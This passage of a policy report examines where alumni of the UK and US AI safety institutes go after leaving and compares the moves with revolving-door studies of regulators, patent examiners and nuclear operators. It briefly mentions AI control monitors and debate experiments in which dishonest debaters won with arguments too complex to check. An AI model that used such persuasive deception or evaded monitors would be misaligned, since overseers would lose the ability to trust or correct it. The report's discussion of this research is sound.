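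Non-profits also take staff from public institutions. Irving co-founded Resolution, a non-profit, to work on making AI systems behave as intended even when they are far more capable than people. It took several researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project. AISI's strategy principal, Brigit Goebelbecker, is leaving after two years to run another non-profit, according to CAIF, the foundation that appointed her. Resolution says that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and that it doesn't currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. It therefore relies on others to train its researchers, as does a company that hires only experienced testers.

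In the United States, the government itself has done much of the damage. Frazier warned that AI companies might gain even more influence over the technology's direction if Congress did not make up for the lost expertise. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk estimates that the US centre has had a permanent leader for only about half of its existence. Stopping alumni from joining companies would not prevent such gaps in leadership.

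### Irving's argument for independent work

Besides the needs of public labs, another argument for keeping experienced researchers outside companies is Irving's view that company safety teams work within too narrow a range. In *Reflections on AISI*, he accepts that some work is easiest inside a company, such as research that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the workings of the most advanced models. But he complains that people there come to treat this part of the field as the important part.

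Irving's main example is theory, which he says the companies hardly do because experiments have worked so well for them. But today's experiments all use models that are still worse than people in important respects, and he expects models to behave differently once they surpass the people supervising them. He thinks mathematics may show what could go wrong then, before anyone has built such a model to test.

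Irving illustrates the difficulty with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Its designers hope that the honest side will have an advantage. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the method with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won by giving an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say that there must be a mistake, but the other could ask where it was. Barnes had fixed several earlier weaknesses but could not fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

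The example partly counts against him, because the experiments took place inside a company. It shows that companies can do this kind of research, though not that they do enough of it. Some evidence also suggests that outside work can influence them. When AISI began research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misbehaving model can do, no developer had such protections. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. He doesn't claim that AISI's research caused this, and the companies may have had their own reasons.

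In the June interview, Tom Reed, who had worked on pre-release testing at AISI, also asked Irving whether researchers who are very concerned about safety are wrong to work at AI companies. Irving replied that "on the margin they are in fact wrong", and that many should leave for government. The companies already have many safety researchers, so one more probably adds less there than in a government or a non-profit, and if one left, the company would partly make up for it by having others take over the work. The published summary presents his view as general advice to move to government or independent non-profits, but in his full answer he adds that it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

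An alumnus who leaves AISI for OpenAI makes the opposite move to the one Irving recommends. But Irving's reasoning also weakens the claim that alumni speed companies up. If the company would have found someone else to do most of the work, the alumnus probably adds little to either its speed or its safety. Critics who argue that the same person makes little difference to safety but a large difference to capabilities need to explain why the company can replace the safety work more easily than the capabilities work.

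Irving has a stake in the answer because he was recruiting for Resolution and had encouraged people to join AISI. But he followed his own advice by co-founding a non-profit instead of returning to a company.

### Credibility without changed conduct

Critics also accuse companies of hiring respected evaluators for their reputations. Outsiders can't see how a company makes its safety decisions, so they may judge the company partly by who works there. Alumni of a public lab are particularly useful here because people associate the lab with independence. An official who knows and trusts a former tester may worry less about the tester's new employer, even if the company gives that person no say over releases.

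Hiring a former public evaluator is good evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would have found it harder to hire one. If evaluators would accept the same job at the same pay from either kind of company, outsiders learn nothing about the company from their presence, though it may still reassure them. This is a plausible account of how reputation works, but the known appointments of alumni don't show that any company hired them to improve its reputation.

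Defenders of these hires can reply that reputation also gives the employee some power. A respected evaluator who resigns and explains why could leave the company more embarrassed than if it had never hired them. The company therefore has a reason to keep such people satisfied, especially the more it advertises them. An employee can also limit how much credibility the company gains from the hire, as Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic while stating publicly that no company has an adequate plan.

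This threat works only if the evaluator learns of the bad conduct, is free to describe it and is willing to give up the job and perhaps some shares. Resolution's founders considered joining a company and decided against it, partly because they might need to raise the alarm and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". Outsiders can see whether a company that has hired a well-known evaluator starts to publish less favorable results about its own models, or delays a release because of them. If only its press statements change, the critics are probably right.

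## Where alumni have gone and what work they took up

Neither institute publishes figures on how many people leave or where they go. Employers' announcements, staff profiles and press reports identify eleven people who have left one of the institutes and whose next job is publicly known. Three joined frontier companies, six went to non-profits or universities, and two took other government posts. None has publicly taken up capabilities work. But eleven people are too few to represent everyone who has left, and they were included partly because they were easy to find.

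### Moves into companies

The two researchers on the list who joined a company both went to OpenAI, and both still work on much the same problems. Tomek Korbak worked on AI control at the UK institute, and his job at OpenAI, monitoring AI agents, is in the same field. Ollie Matthews was on the institute's control team and is now on OpenAI's alignment team. MATS lists his interests as control and red-teaming. In AI control, at least, a company has hired people from a public lab for safety work they already knew how to do.

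Before he joined the public lab, however, Korbak had worked at Anthropic on making models more honest, and his doctorate, according to MATS, was on training models with human feedback. OpenAI may have hired him for any of this experience.

Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the US institute, ran an organisation that tested models, but she was not a tester herself. Concordia lists her background as a law degree, economic policy posts under Presidents Obama and Biden, and a senior job at a financial technology start-up. At Anthropic she works on beneficial uses of AI, which is neither safety testing nor capabilities work. She may have brought the institute's priorities with her, but her move is not evidence that evaluation skills reach companies.

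Paul Christiano is harder to classify because he hasn't left the US centre. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that he would join its board while remaining a senior technical adviser to the centre. The foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

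Christiano also joins the foundation committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. This gives him a clearer formal say over safety there than any of the three alumni at companies appears to have. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, before either public lab existed, so the foundation had good reason to want him even without his government experience. His new role limits what he can do at the US centre, where he will recuse himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, a large part of the centre's work.

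### Moves to non-profits, universities and other government posts

In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving gives family reasons for leaving the UK institute. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to keep advising the institute. Two colleagues, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, helped him found Resolution. Pfau came from the institute's alignment team, and Holness-Tofts had run strategy and operations for its Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they had joined forces with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. Resolution does not name the other alignment researchers who followed them from the institute.

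The new organisation can afford to compete for staff. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, the whole sum is about £119 million, or 1.8 times the UK institute's annual budget, though it may have to last for several years. Resolution says it pays well above the norms for non-profits and universities but won't match the shares that frontier companies offer. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California. Some of the expertise that the UK institute built up is therefore leaving both the government and the country.

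Alumni who stay out of companies may still influence them. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the UK institute, now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that he is relaunching a fellowship there that prepares people for AI safety jobs. Some of its fellows could well end up at companies. At the UK institute, he helped develop a course on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. He complains of rigid promotion structures in government and of security clearance rules that can exclude experts who have not lived long in Britain from classified discussions, but he does not say that either made him leave.

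Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped create the UK institute, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* lists him as a visiting fellow at Oxford, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, and a vice-chair leading the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a role that can affect several companies at once. The EU published the code in July 2025, so this profile is probably out of date and he may have changed jobs.

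Two former directors of the UK institute are still in government, so the state has kept whatever they learned there. Oliver Ilott, the first director, was promoted to interim head of AI in the institute's parent department in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that he returned there in summer 2026, which made his time at the institute much like a secondment. The British and American governments have also agreed to exchange staff between their two institutes, so some people who leave one may move to the other.

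| Kind of work | Person and former role | New role | Date of move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety | Tomek Korbak, control and safety cases, UK | OpenAI, monitoring AI agents | Not stated | MATS |
| Company safety | Ollie Matthews, control team, UK | OpenAI, alignment team | Not stated | MATS |
| Other company work | Elizabeth Kelly, founding director, US | Anthropic, head of Beneficial Deployments | Not stated | Concordia |
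| Non-profit | Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist, UK | Resolution, co-founder | 2026 | Resolution |
| Non-profit | Jacob Pfau, alignment team, UK | Resolution, co-founder | 2026 | Resolution |
| Non-profit | Alex Holness-Tofts, strategy and operations, UK | Resolution, co-founder | 2026 | MATS |
| Non-profit | Peter Wallich, senior AI risk adviser, UK | Constellation Institute, research programme manager | Not stated | GovInsider |
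| Non-profit | Brigit Goebelbecker, strategy principal, UK | CAIF, chief executive | October 2026 | CAIF |
| Academia and public policy | Nitarshan Rajkumar, co-founder and policy adviser, UK | Oxford, Cambridge and the EU code | Left August 2024 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Government | Oliver Ilott, founding director, UK | Interim director general for AI | 2025 | Transformer |
| Government | Adam Beaumont, interim director, UK | GCHQ | Summer 2026 | UKTN |

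The table omits Christiano and Jade Leung because each still has a role at their institute. Leung is combining hers with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office. The table also omits Chris Fall, who resigned as director of the US centre in July 2026, because his next job isn't public.

### What the list leaves out

The table shows no alumni doing capabilities work, but this is weak evidence that they avoid it. The information on both moves to OpenAI comes from the website of MATS, which profiles people who work on AI safety. A tester who left to make models faster or more capable would have little reason to appear there, and the change would not be clear from a title such as Member of Technical Staff. The table also includes no researchers who have left the US centre.

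The table probably omits most leavers. If the UK institute lost only 10% of its hundred or so technical staff each year, it would produce about ten technical alumni a year, but the table names only four in nearly three years. The institute was smaller at first, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Two of the four went to OpenAI, and the other two went to Resolution as part of one joint venture. Resolution's founders considered joining a company together instead, and if they had, all four researchers would now be at companies.

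A proper turnover rate would divide the number of leavers in a year by the average number of staff, but even the number of staff is uncertain. CAIF writes that during Goebelbecker's two years at the UK institute, it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds, well above the total in The Star.

Official records of civil servants' next jobs don't fill the gap. Under the UK's Business Appointment Rules, civil servants need approval for some of the jobs they take after leaving. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the parent of the AI Security Institute, published its decisions on four people for January to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The head of AI incubation joined the Tony Blair Institute, two officials went to technology firms, and the director of communications went to the England and Wales Cricket Board. None of their titles mentions the AI Security Institute. All four seem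 to have been fairly senior, so an ordinary researcher's move to OpenAI would probably never appear in such a list.

DSIT's conditions on the four leavers are more useful than its count of them. All four must keep privileged information to themselves, and they may not lobby the government for their new employers for one year, or two in one case. They may still have day-to-day contact with the department. On similar terms, an alumnus at a company could presumably warn officials about a dangerous test result but could not use the same contacts to argue against a new rule. If someone checks compliance, such terms would prevent much of what critics fear from alumni's contacts while keeping the benefits supporters hope for.

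Some evidence links workload at the UK institute to strain among its staff, but it does not yet show how many have resigned because of it. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, says several employees have gone on sick leave because of stress. It attributes low morale and burnout to the intense schedule for testing unreleased models and to worry about how fast the technology is advancing. It also says many researchers are resigning because of exhaustion or doubts about the safety of their work, but it does not distinguish the institute's staff from those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

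### Matt Clifford and other political hires

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused a dispute in Parliament, which no researcher's move appears to have done. When he joined the company in early September 2026, he intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science and is a customer of Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the responsible department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company.

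Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that Matt Clifford's posts at ARIA and Anthropic were a clear conflict of interest. In the letter, published by the committee as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what protected the commercially valuable information that ARIA collects, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Three days later, Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA so that his new job did not become a distraction, as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) also reports. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looks for a successor.

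A tester who resigns from a public lab and then joins a company doesn't face this conflict, because they don't hold both posts at once, although they may know confidential information about rival companies' models. Christiano's position is much closer to Clifford's, because he holds a public role and a role at an AI developer at the same time and relies on recusal to keep them apart. His recusal is broader than Clifford's was, since it covers every model evaluation and not only OpenAI's.

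Clifford's new job is to deal with governments, so even success in it would not show that alumni bring testing skills or safety norms into companies. The same is true of politicians the companies have recruited, such as the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne, who works for OpenAI. Counting such people as alumni would make the flow into companies look larger without adding evidence about testers.

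### Recruits from the companies

People also move from companies into public labs, and the UK institute has relied on such hires from early on. When AISI had just over 30 technical staff, it advertised that they included senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but did not say how many. Irving wrote in 2024, after his own move from DeepMind, that people often asked him about the move because they were considering something similar.

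Some alumni return to industry. Korbak and Christiano both worked at a frontier company before joining a public lab, and both now have roles at OpenAI. It is hard to tell how much of such a person's skill or caution came from the public lab, which weakens the claims of both sides.

In the United States, having worked for a particular AI company can disqualify someone from a government AI post. Collin Burns, who left as director of the US centre after four days in April 2026, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration, having told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

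Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives a milder account for the Daily Signal, in which the Commerce Department picked Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The two accounts are compatible on timing, since new employees are often still completing paperwork in their first week. Unlike the other account, Mitchell's gives no reason for the change. Fall had spent almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had no comparable tie to a frontier company.

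If the Post is right, the objection was to Anthropic, not to industry experience in general. The centre has kept Christiano as an adviser despite his new role at OpenAI's parent charity. Still, an Anthropic researcher considering a job at the US centre now has to take into account that a quarrel between the company and the White House could end that job within a week. If company researchers stop applying for that reason, the centre will depend more on recruits it has to train itself, and will lose more when they leave.

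### What a training programme's figures can add

Little is known about alumni of the public labs, so the closest substitute is information about people who trained in AI safety elsewhere. MATS runs a 12-week programme in which researchers from companies, non-profits and the UK institute mentor newcomers. In a recruitment post, MATS reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. A later MATS post gives similar shares and a total of 446 fellows over four years.

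These figures suggest that most people who train in safety research stay in it, but they don't show how many go to companies. MATS says more than 200 alumni work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute and METR. That total includes alumni at companies, a public lab and non-profits. Neither post gives the share of alumni who do capabilities work. The remaining 20% could be improving models at a frontier company, studying for doctorates in other subjects or looking for work.

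The posts also give no response rate. If, hypothetically, 70% of alumni had answered a survey and 80% of them worked in safety, the true share among all alumni could be anything from 56%, if none of the others did, to 86%, if all of them did. Alumni who had left the field might well be less likely to reply, which would make the published figure too high. MATS was also using these numbers to attract applicants, so it had a reason to present them favourably.

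"Working on AI safety" is a broad description. A person on a company's safety team counts as a success for MATS even if the company mainly uses their work to release products sooner. Whether alumni of public labs carry safety culture into companies depends more on their effect on the company than on the name of their team.

Even a perfect survey of MATS fellows would be an uncertain guide to people who leave the public labs. People apply to MATS because they want careers in AI safety, whereas the UK institute also employs operations staff, policy officials and former intelligence officers. MATS fellows also need a new position when the 12-week programme ends, but an institute researcher who joins OpenAI has usually chosen to leave a job, perhaps because of pay, family or exhaustion, and those who leave may differ from colleagues who stay.

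The two groups also overlap. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profiles a former fellow who now leads the UK institute's work on model transparency. MATS can count him as an alumnus who stayed in safety, but he still works at the institute, so his career doesn't yet show where people go after leaving it. MATS could provide more relevant evidence by reporting separately on people in its network who have worked at the institute and moved on. Its website already profiles at least three: Korbak, Matthews and Holness-Tofts.

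## What other industries show about staff who move from public bodies to companies

Eleven known moves are too few to show whether alumni change the companies they join. Researchers have studied much larger groups who made similar moves, including bank supervisors, securities lawyers and patent examiners. Most left public bodies that can punish a company or refuse it something it needs. Neither public lab has that power, so these studies are only a rough guide to what former AI testers will do.

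### Financial firms that hire former regulators

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) examined what happens to American financial firms after they hire someone from a financial regulator. They searched the career histories of senior executives and directors between 2001 and 2015 for earlier jobs at six regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to a later paper, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, they covered 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one senior executive or director who had worked for one of these regulators.

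Firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator. In the following quarter, their firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. They also reduced their debt relative to their capital, partly by paying smaller dividends. Firms with a former regulator were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Most of these effects were stronger when the recruit came from an agency that supervises how much risk banks take. The fall in risk did not appear when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory experience, or someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

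*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* also contains a comparison that casts doubt on whether alumni make companies safer. Some chief executives gained regulatory experience without their own firms choosing it, when banks elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, and their firms did not become less risky. Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators because they already see a need to reduce risk, perhaps after pressure from the regulator. If so, the hire is part of a change the firm had already chosen.

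The comparison isn't perfect. Chief executives learn less about supervision from a part-time board seat than regulators do from years of examining banks, so former regulators may still have known how to carry out a change that the firm wanted but could not manage alone. The study also concerns executives and directors, who have far more authority than the two researchers who joined OpenAI. Finally, share prices reflect risk to investors, and an AI company could become safer for its shareholders while putting everyone else at greater risk.

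Anyone who studies alumni at frontier companies will face the same problem of cause and effect. If a company hires five former public testers and then starts to delay releases after failed tests, the testers may have persuaded it, or it may have hired them because it had already decided to be more careful. Internal plans from before the hires would help distinguish these explanations, as would a case in which alumni joined for an unrelated reason, such as the company buying a start-up where they worked.

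### When hired engineers pass on what they know

A company can hire an expert and still learn little from them. In *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied when knowledge does transfer, using the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Patents cite earlier inventions, so if the new employer's patents begin to cite an engineer's previous work, the engineer probably brought some of that knowledge with them.

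Song and colleagues found that hired engineers were more likely to transfer knowledge to their new employer when the firm relied less on its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technical areas. The weakness for this report is that the evidence comes from patents, which record inventions and would not show whether an engineer had taught colleagues to question a suspicious test result. A citation also does not prove that the firm would have missed the idea without the hire.

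If the same conditions apply to AI testing, an alumnus will teach a company most in a field where it has little experience. Tomek Korbak and Ollie Matthews joined a company that already worked on their subjects, so they may have brought less that was new to it than a specialist in biological weapons would bring to a company that had none. Engineers also passed on more when they worked outside a company's core areas, which is a problem for supporters because decisions about what to train and when to release it are central to a frontier company's business.

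### Strict and lenient officials

The prospect of a company job may also change how officials behave before they leave. They could go easy on firms that might hire them, which is one route to regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Under the "schooling" hypothesis, officials who hope to leave instead have a reason to master difficult rules and enforce them strictly, because firms will pay for that expertise. But these officials may also favour needlessly complicated rules, which make people who understand them more valuable.

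A tester at a public lab who wanted a job at OpenAI might soften a report on an OpenAI model, or might instead look for the most impressive flaw in the model.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested the two hypotheses using 34,064 CVs that current and former American bank regulators had posted on a professional networking site. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have done so if they were trading leniency for jobs. Agencies also hired more staff at those times, and hiring rose by more than departures.

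The pattern fits schooling better than capture, but it comes from aggregate data, which cannot show whether a particular official went easy on the bank that later hired them. Strict enforcement may also make banks want more people who understand it, whatever those people did in their last job. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve".

Their data also show that regulators have found it harder to keep staff. About 88% of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. In the earlier hypothetical example of a public lab's recruit, the state needed a fourth year to recover its spending.

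deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, which a journal published the next year, could follow individual officials. They identified 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 100 of the lawyers later joined private law firms. To judge how hard each lawyer had pressed a case, deHaan and colleagues looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

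In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined private firms won larger amounts than their colleagues, but the two groups were alike on the other measures. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. These firms seem to have wanted the lawyers who had been hardest to beat.

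Some of the evidence suggested capture. Lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker enforcers by some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their future firm already employed many SEC alumni. Lawyers may find it easier to get a job through contacts when former colleagues already work at the firm.

The study's main weakness is that it begins only after the SEC has filed a civil case, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. As an indirect check, deHaan and colleagues reasoned that the SEC can hardly avoid filing charges in a scandal that the press is following, so a lawyer who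 wanted to do a firm a favour would have to do it later, in the choice of charges. They found no sign of such favours.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of capture comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied the office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a 2018 working paper they revised in 2024. Their data cover just over a million applications and include the names of the examiner and the filing firm for each.

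Their model is simple. Examiner *i* gives firm *j* an amount of protection

*y*ᵢⱼ = *θx*ᵢⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *x* is how much the examiner wants to work at the firm and the last two terms are the protection the examiner honestly thinks it should have. Capture means that *θ* is above zero, so that wanting a job there leads to better treatment. The difficulty is that *η* may rise and fall with *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work may both approve more of its applications and apply for a job there, without any favour at all.

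Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) to firms that later hired them. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, so it is not only due to generous examiners being the ones who leave. Examiners also could not easily have picked out good applications from firms they favoured, because the patent office assigns applications within each technical field more or less at random.

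Three further findings make honest admiration a less likely explanation. Examiners were more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points in the most demanding comparison, as they might be if they wanted to work in that area but did not yet know which firms would have vacancies. The favouritism was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, whereas those who stayed were not, and the location of an examiner's university predicts where they will look for work. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

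Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or even ordinary politeness towards people one hopes to work with, would produce the same figures as an explicit deal. They also decline to recommend a ban on such moves, because a ban might discourage good people from joining the office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the researchers could observe different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how one official treated different firms. Lucca and colleagues had data only on staff moving in and out of agencies, and deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. An official who was strict in general but lenient to one favoured bank would look strict in the last two studies.

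The jobs also reward different conduct, as the table shows. Its middle columns are partly inference, since none of the studies measured them directly.

| Officials | What a new employer wants | Who might notice leniency | Conduct before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Someone who understands supervision | Other supervisors, or everyone if the bank fails | Not observed for individuals; more leave when enforcement is strict |
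| SEC trial lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Someone who can win against the SEC | Judges, colleagues and the press | Tougher, with some exceptions |
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Someone who can get applications approved | A busy supervisor | More lenient to future employers |

Trial lawyers show their skill by winning in public, while patent examiners work largely alone. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality. The covering letter for each decision names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows which examiner to credit for a favorable decision.

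Other researchers have also found that the effects vary by agency. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the evidence on patents with their concern that SEC division heads may bring cultural biases with them. Such biases may be temporary. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes the opposite move, from industry to regulator, and reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades over time.

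An ambitious tester at the UK institute has the lawyer's incentive to be thorough, because breaking through a model's safeguards is impressive and the company's engineers see who did it. But the tester also has the examiner's opportunity to be lenient. Much of the work is confidential, so few people outside the team could tell if a tester stopped probing a model an hour early or described a serious weakness as moderate. There are only a handful of frontier companies, so nearly every model a tester examines belongs to a possible employer. The institutes could check for favouritism much as Tabakovic and Wollmann did, by comparing how severely departing testers had graded their future employer's models and those of its rivals, but so few testers leave that it would take years to collect enough cases.

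### Navy veterans and Three Mile Island

American nuclear power comes closest to fulfilling the hope that people can carry a safety culture from a public body into companies. Its history also suggests that they may bring unwanted influences with them.

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme for about three decades and became famous for his strict standards of training and personal responsibility. Civilian power companies hired many of the people his programme had trained, since few others had operated a reactor. According to Devanney's blog post *TMI Lessons*, these hires included all four operators on duty when the country's worst commercial nuclear accident began at Three Mile Island. The post calls them "Navy vets".

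The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when several water pumps stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The operators' next actions depended on a tank called the pressurizer, which contains water with a cushion of steam above it and keeps the cooling water at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that the operators had learned to watch the water level in this tank, because a high level normally meant that the reactor had enough water. But with the valve at the top of the tank stuck open, steam forming elsewhere in the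 system pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The operators saw the high water level and feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water and losing the cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

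Some people trace the operators' priority to the Navy. They argue that a submarine's reactor is small and produces little heat once it has shut down, so its crew can reasonably worry more about going solid than about a shortage of water. The core at Three Mile Island held some 100 tons of uranium and stayed dangerously hot for much longer, so by this account the same habit would have been disastrous there.

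The *Report of the President's Commission* supports only part of this story. The commission found that the operators "were conditioned to maintain the specified water level in the pressurizer", but it blamed their confusion on poor training at the plant, confusing written procedures and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents. It also said it had not looked at the military uses of nuclear energy, so it had no basis for comparing the Navy's training with the power company's. The naval explanation may be correct, but it needs evidence from another source.

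An earlier incident gives some reason to doubt the Navy explanation. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open in almost the same way at another plant, Davis-Besse, where Derivan was the shift supervisor. As the title of his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* suggests, he thinks the crew at Three Mile Island followed their training. The commission reports that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, warned 13 months before the accident that operators in a similar case had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He asked for clear new instructions, but none followed. When two crews make the same mistake, a likely cause is something they share, such as the supplier's guidance. Both crews may also have included Navy veterans, so this does not rule out the Navy's influence.

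Whichever training was at fault, the operators had learned a rule without understanding well enough when it would fail. An alumnus of a public lab could make a similar mistake at a company. Someone who has spent three years testing chatbots before release may be reassured when a model refuses every dangerous request, even if the real problem is an unreleased system that already runs for days at a time on the company's network.

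### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The power companies responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their own plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine and its first nuclear surface ship. In an admiring account for the American Nuclear Society, a man who served on one of those ships credits Wilkinson's "dogged insistence on excellence" with great improvements in civilian reactors.

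Joseph Rees gives a fuller account in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a case study of INPO. Veterans of Rickover's programme held many of its senior posts, and they wanted power companies to run reactors more like the Navy did, with detailed procedures, constant training and close attention to small failures. Teams that included engineers from other companies inspected and graded each plant. INPO then disclosed the grades to the chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those with badly graded plants had to face their peers.

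The companies had good reason to care, because after Three Mile Island each knew that another accident anywhere in the country might turn the public against all of them. Rees's title refers to this shared risk. Membership of INPO also affected a company's insurance. So besides their good habits, the veterans had an organisation with access to every plant and employers who feared another accident.

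INPO's pressure was not always enough. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to deal with its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's persuasion worked partly because everyone knew the regulator could take harsher action.

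American reactors became more reliable in the 1980s, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the Navy veterans, because there was no comparable group of plants without them. Over the same years, the regulator also became stricter, and companies rebuilt their training and improved their equipment. A case study can show how the veterans could have improved reliability, but it is a poor way to measure how much they did.

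Rickover's methods suggest why the veterans needed INPO. Duncan writes in *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* that the programme had only one ultimate authority, and that naval officers and industry executives who were slow to learn this were likely to lose their jobs. A veteran who went to work in a power station's control room had Rickover's training but none of his power to remove people, and INPO gave some of the veterans part of that power.

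### Baxter's managers in biotechnology

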